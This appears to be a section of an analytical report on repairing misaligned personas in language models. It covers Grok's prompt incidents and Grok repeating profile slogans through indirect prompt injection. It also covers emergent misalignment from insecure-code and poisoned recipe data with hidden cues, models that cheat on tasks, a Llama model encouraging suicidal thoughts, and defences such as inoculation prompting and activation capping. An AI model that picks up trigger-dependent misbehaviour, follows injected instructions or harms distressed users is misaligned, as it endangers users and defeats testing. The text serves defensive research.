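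The line permitting "politically incorrect" claims probably soon returned to Grok's prompt. The Decoder dates its return to 15 July, and MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found it in the prompt on GitHub, with the condition that such claims be well substantiated. Business Ghana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reported instead that the mid-July update seemed to have removed the line. Both accounts could be right, because xAI kept separate prompts for different models. The Decoder had noticed on 11 July that the line was in Grok 4's prompt but no longer in Grok 3's. Its return would suggest that xAI had deleted it as a precaution and no longer thought it dangerous.

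xAI patched the surname fault by telling Grok to distrust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching them. Willison noted that xAI later added the words "even when asked". Users had presumably been asking Grok to do those searches.

A more thorough version of this idea separates instructions from user posts everywhere. The software puts markers around the thread, and the model is trained to treat the text between them as material to answer, never as a command. This helps against a post that tells the bot to ignore its rules, but much less against a change of tone. It would not have blocked the July lines, which told Grok to reflect the tone of the post. Those lines were in Grok's own prompt, so even a model that separated instructions from posts perfectly would have obeyed them.

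Separation would not have helped in August 2026 either, when users got Grok to repeat slogans from their profiles. International Business Times UK describes the trick as indirect prompt injection, in which hostile instructions are hidden in data. But Grok was following a user's request to copy out the slogans, and users are allowed to give it instructions. Checking the reply before it was posted would have been a better defence. The posts soon disappeared and some of the accounts were banned, but the newspaper found no announced change to Grok.

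xAI's record since July 2025 is mixed. No later report describes another stray block of instructions, so the repair to the prompt system may have held. Users could still push the bot into bad replies, though, as the episodes of November 2025 and March 2026 suggest. This is thin evidence, because xAI has explained less over time. It did not immediately answer reporters in March 2026, according to StartupCafe, and issued no formal statement in August. A prompt fault that the company never disclosed would look the same from outside.

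### Rollback, retraining and weight edits

If a company still has a good earlier version of the model, rolling back to it is the cleanest fix for a training failure. But a rollback also discards everything else in the update, which for GPT-4o included better use of memory and fresher data. It doesn't help if every version has the fault, which was roughly Musk's complaint about Grok's foundation model.

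Corrective training keeps the improvements and adds good examples. It works well on standard tests, and little of GPT-4o's misalignment remained afterwards, even under the coding prompt. *Conditional misalignment* summarises a less encouraging result from MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, whose models had learned to cheat on tasks and had become broadly misaligned. Safety training on chat-style prompts eliminated misalignment in chat tests, the kind of situation it covered, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent.

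Dubiński and colleagues also tested whether a little bad data does harm when most of the data is good. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which used fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

| Model and training | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers when the prompt contained a cue |
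|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% good chat | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |

The cue in the first two rows was a system prompt that asked for answers in the form of a Python string. In the third, it was a note that the material was for a class. That row qualifies the educational control described earlier, because a harmless reason for the bad code did not fully protect GPT-4.1. (It did better with GPT-4o, at 0.3%.)

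*Conditional misalignment* explains the pattern by arguing that a model can lower its training loss either by changing its general behavior or by learning a habit that depends on features of the training examples. Good data mostly removes the general change. The remaining habit is hard for testers to find, because someone who doesn't know what was in the bad data is unlikely to ask about fishing trips.

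Nadaf tried three kinds of edit to remove the bad disposition from the finished weights, and all of them failed. The first was meant to remove a persistent bad character while keeping the model's ability to portray one, but it damaged that ability at least as much as the character. The second was the subtraction described earlier, which removed too little of the weight change to matter.

For the third, Nadaf projected the persona subspace out of the weights that write into the activations. To test whether this edit had removed the disposition or only hidden it, Nadaf steered the edited model toward the bad persona at rising strengths. If the edit had removed something, the model should have needed stronger steering, but it adopted the persona at the same strength as the unedited model. When Nadaf extracted the persona directions again from the edited model, about 97% of the result lay inside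 the subspace that the edit was supposed to have cleared.

All three edits used the same rough method of translating activation directions into weights, and Nadaf scored them by log-probability margins rather than having a judge read the model's replies. A better-targeted edit may still work. The steering check is useful either way, because a company could run it on any claimed repair.

### Inoculation prompting

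A developer can change what a bad dataset teaches by adding one line to it. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, demonstrated this with arithmetic questions whose answers were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. Suppose that the developer wants the capitals but not the Spanish. The method has three steps:

1. Put the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." before every training example, and leave the questions and answers alone.
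2. Fine-tune as usual.
3. Use the finished model without that line.

GPT-4.1 trained in this way answered new questions in English, often in capitals. Trained on the unmodified data, it had picked up both habits.

For emergent misalignment, the line was "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When trained with this line, GPT-4.1 still learned to write insecure code but very rarely gave misaligned answers to other questions. The same line worked on a dataset in which the assistant says it has unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on that dataset without the line had also caused some broad misalignment, for reasons nobody fully understands. The content of the line matters. A placebo with nearly the same wording as a successful line, but no mention of flawed code, gave no protection.

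*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes the mechanism as explaining away. Write $s_0$ for a neutral system prompt and $s_{\text{inoc}}$ for the added line. The effect of the line on a training answer $y$ is

$$A(x,y) = \log p_\theta(y \mid s_{\text{inoc}}, x) - \log p_\theta(y \mid s_0, x)$$

which is how much more likely the answer becomes once the prompt has asked for it. Training has to make up only the remaining distance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training aims to give the bad answer a probability of 0.9, and that the model gives it 0.001 under a neutral prompt. The gap is $\log(0.9/0.001)$, or about 6.8. If the added line alone raises the probability to 0.2, the gap shrinks to $\log(0.9/0.2)$, about 1.5, and the weights have much less to learn about being bad.

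A line should therefore protect better the more strongly it brings out the behaviour by itself, and *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that Wichers and colleagues found such a correlation. Well-behaved models are harder to inoculate for this reason. In the *Inoculation Adapters* experiments, the lines often failed to elicit bad medical advice or broad misalignment from the original model, perhaps because it refused. The researchers tried ten rewordings of one line, and "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor" brought out the most bad behaviour.

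When Drake and Eberstadt used inoculation on a Qwen model trained on insecure code, misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to zero. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported reductions of 75% to 90% in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning. *Conditional misalignment* reports that Anthropic has begun using the method to train Claude.

The drawback is that the added line can later trigger the behavior it was meant to prevent. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against the Hitler persona with the line "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without inoculation, the model claimed to be Hitler in 31% of replies, while seven of ten inoculated models did so in at most 1%. When the researchers put the line back in the prompt, the rate was close to 100%. Some of the models adopted the persona even when the prompt said "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Inoculation therefore turns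 a weight-level failure into one that needs both the new weights and a certain kind of prompt.

The effect also appears when developers inoculate during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and the assistant's final training. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word to mark the bad data. Misalignment on tasks like those in training was 0.21 without a cue, 0.51 when the system prompt contained the invented word, and 0.43 when it only mentioned a simulation.

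A prompt's wording is a poor guide to whether it will bring back behaviour that inoculation prompting suppressed. In tests on Qwen models, *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the model's activations just before a reply with those from the inoculated training examples. The more similar the activations were, the more of the suppressed behaviour came back, and this similarity was a better predictor than similarity of words or meaning. The evidence is only correlational, but it suggests that a company could screen a proposed system prompt for this risk before using it.

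Developers can also make the training line less likely to trigger misaligned answers. When prompted with that line, inoculated GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. For DeepSeek-V3.1, switching to training data that included written reasoning cut the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes adding the line only to examples that show the unwanted trait. The other examples get varied prompts, including some with the opposite meaning, so that the model learns to respond to a narrower set of cues.

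### Working on directions during training

Concept-ablation fine-tuning, a method from Casademunt and colleagues, prevents misalignment by changing the model's activations during training. The developer finds directions that seem to carry the unwanted concept, projects them out while the model trains, and then uses the model without the projection. Drake and Eberstadt report that the method reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-weight Qwen coding model and about sixfold in a Mistral model. Nadaf points out that the directions come from a model that has already gone through the bad training, so the developer has to train a misaligned model first. Nadaf's own projection doesn't require this, but it removed the narrow behaviour along with the misalignment.

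Steering a model away from a bad persona during training can backfire. When Drake and Eberstadt tried this on a model learning from bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%, and the result held in three training runs. Steering along random directions caused no such rise. Chen and colleagues instead steered toward the bad trait during training, which kept the model from acquiring it.

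Steering toward the trait during training supplies some of what the model would otherwise learn from the bad data, so the weights change less. An inoculation line works the same way. Steering away gives the training more to overcome, so the weights change more, and that extra change remains when the steering stops. This doesn't explain why projecting a direction out works, since that also suppresses the trait. Drake and Eberstadt think that removal helps when the bad persona is a shortcut to some other skill, such as coding, and can do harm when the training data is itself openly bad advice.

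### Capping activations

A company can also leave the prompt and the weights alone and correct the persona while the model writes. Lu and colleagues call their version activation capping. They measure where replies normally fall along the Assistant Axis and intervene only when an activation leaves that range. With $\hat v$ for the axis scaled to length one and $\tau$ for the lower limit of the range,

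$$h \rightarrow h + \max(0,\ \tau - h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

If the lower limit is 10 and an activation measures 4 along the axis, the software adds 6. If it measures 14, the software leaves it unchanged. Ordinary steering would shift both activations by the same amount, even though the second needed no correction.

In the researchers' tests, capping reduced harmful and bizarre replies without degrading the models' capabilities, both when a conversation had drifted and when a user had deliberately prompted a bad persona. For example, it mitigated the harm in the conversation where Llama encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

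Capping thus acts on a symptom that prompted and trained failures share, and it could be useful while engineers are still looking for the cause. But a cap tight enough to stop villains would probably also weaken the pirate persona that a customer has paid for. A trained-in fault might escape the cap altogether, since a model that gives terrible security advice in the manner of a calm consultant may never leave the normal range. Projecting out the specific bad persona at this stage is also only a partial cure. It removed about half of the misalignment in one of Drake and Eberstadt's models, and less in Nadaf's.

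### Fixes that don't match the fault

xAI used a prompt patch to correct Grok 4's habit of looking up Musk's opinions, although the prompt hadn't caused it. Nothing in Grok's published instructions told it to do this. Willison guessed, as The Decoder reported, that the model knew that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. The patch told Grok that its answers "must stem from your independent analysis". This was a reasonable stopgap, but it protects only the products that include it, so a business that runs the same weights under its own prompt gets the old habit back.

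A patch can also make things worse. Tan and colleagues found that the system prompt "You write secure code" could set off broad misalignment in a model that they had inoculated and trained on insecure code. This result and the Hitler models' response to "Never adopt any unexpected characters" are reasons to be cautious about the most natural kind of patch, which names the bad behaviour and forbids it. Researchers had deliberately trained these models on bad data, so the risk in an ordinary product may be small. Still, an engineer should compare the failure rate with and without the patch before relying on it.

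The opposite mismatch is to delete a bad instruction but leave a model that the next one can lead astray just as easily. *Conditional misalignment* comes closest so far to an outside test of this worry about Grok. The system prompts that the researchers tried on GPT-4.1 included two of the three lines that xAI had blamed, the one about not being afraid to offend and the one about reflecting the tone of the post. These lines produced no misalignment in the original GPT-4.1 or in a version trained on secure code. In a version trained on insecure code with an inoculation line, they produced some of the higher rates of misaligned answers in the experiment. Even "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which is close to Musk's own description of Grok, had an effect.

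The same text was therefore harmless with one set of weights and harmful with another. This gives some support to Mowshowitz's early argument that permission to be politically incorrect would not, by itself, have done this to other companies' models. But unlike in July, the questions were neutral, there were no neo-Nazi threads for the model to match, and the prompt lacked the line about replying like a human. Nobody has shown that Grok's training resembled the inoculated model's. If Grok's weights had been that sensitive, one might also have expected more trouble when the "politically incorrect" line returned, although xAI had a new model by then.

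To find out whether deleting the sentence from the prompt is enough, xAI could test the same weights under other careless prompts, written by people who haven't seen the original. If a dozen instructions to be blunt, funny or engaging all produce hateful replies in hostile threads, the deletion isn't enough and the company should retrain the model.

### Resistance to bad instructions and operator control

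One reason to train models to resist such instructions is that there are so many of them. Companies will go on writing careless prompts, and stray code will sometimes add text that nobody chose. Deleting a bad instruction fixes only that one, after it has done damage, whereas training changes the weights, which affect every reply. Lu and colleagues argue that current training ties models only loosely to the Assistant persona, and they want methods that anchor models to it more firmly.

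One candidate is recontextualization, which Azarbal and colleagues developed and *Conditional misalignment* describes. The developer collects answers that a model wrote under prompts discouraging misbehaviour, then trains the model on those answers paired with prompts that permit misbehaviour. The model therefore sees examples of good conduct under bad instructions. Inoculation instead uses examples of bad conduct under such instructions, and a company using it should check that the training hasn't made the model more obedient to them.

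Operators can reasonably reply that they need control over the persona, including unpleasant ones. Game studios and novelists want villains, and so does xAI. In August 2025 its prompts for Grok's role-play characters became public, including an instruction to be a "crazy conspiracy theorist", according to press reports collected in the OECD's *Leaked Grok AI Prompts Reveal Risky and Harmful Personas* (2025). The OECD's monitor classed the matter as a hazard because nobody had reported direct harm. It is hard to train a model not to slip into a Nazi persona by accident without also making it worse at playing a conspiracy theorist when an operator asks for one.

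Nadaf measured a version of this drawback. Preventing training from changing the weights most involved in the bad persona slightly reduced the broad misalignment margin, but the margin for portraying a capable bad author on request also fell, from 9.31 to 3.50. The same constraint on random weight directions left that ability intact.

Deeper anchoring also raises the question of whose preferences the model's character should reflect. Musk thought Grok was too compliant with users and too persistently "woke". Deeper anchoring would fix the first fault but worsen the second unless xAI first trained a character that Musk liked.

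A reasonable compromise is to let operators set the manner and have training set limits on the content. Lambert's sarcastic and caring models suggest that this is feasible, since both declined to help with steroids. xAI's three lines were all about manner, and a model could be blunt, chatty and unafraid to offend without recommending Hitler. The instruction to match the tone of the thread is harder, because tone and content are difficult to separate in a neo-Nazi thread. The limits would also have to hold when the operator means the instruction, because a deliberate line and a forgotten one reach the model as the same text in the same place.
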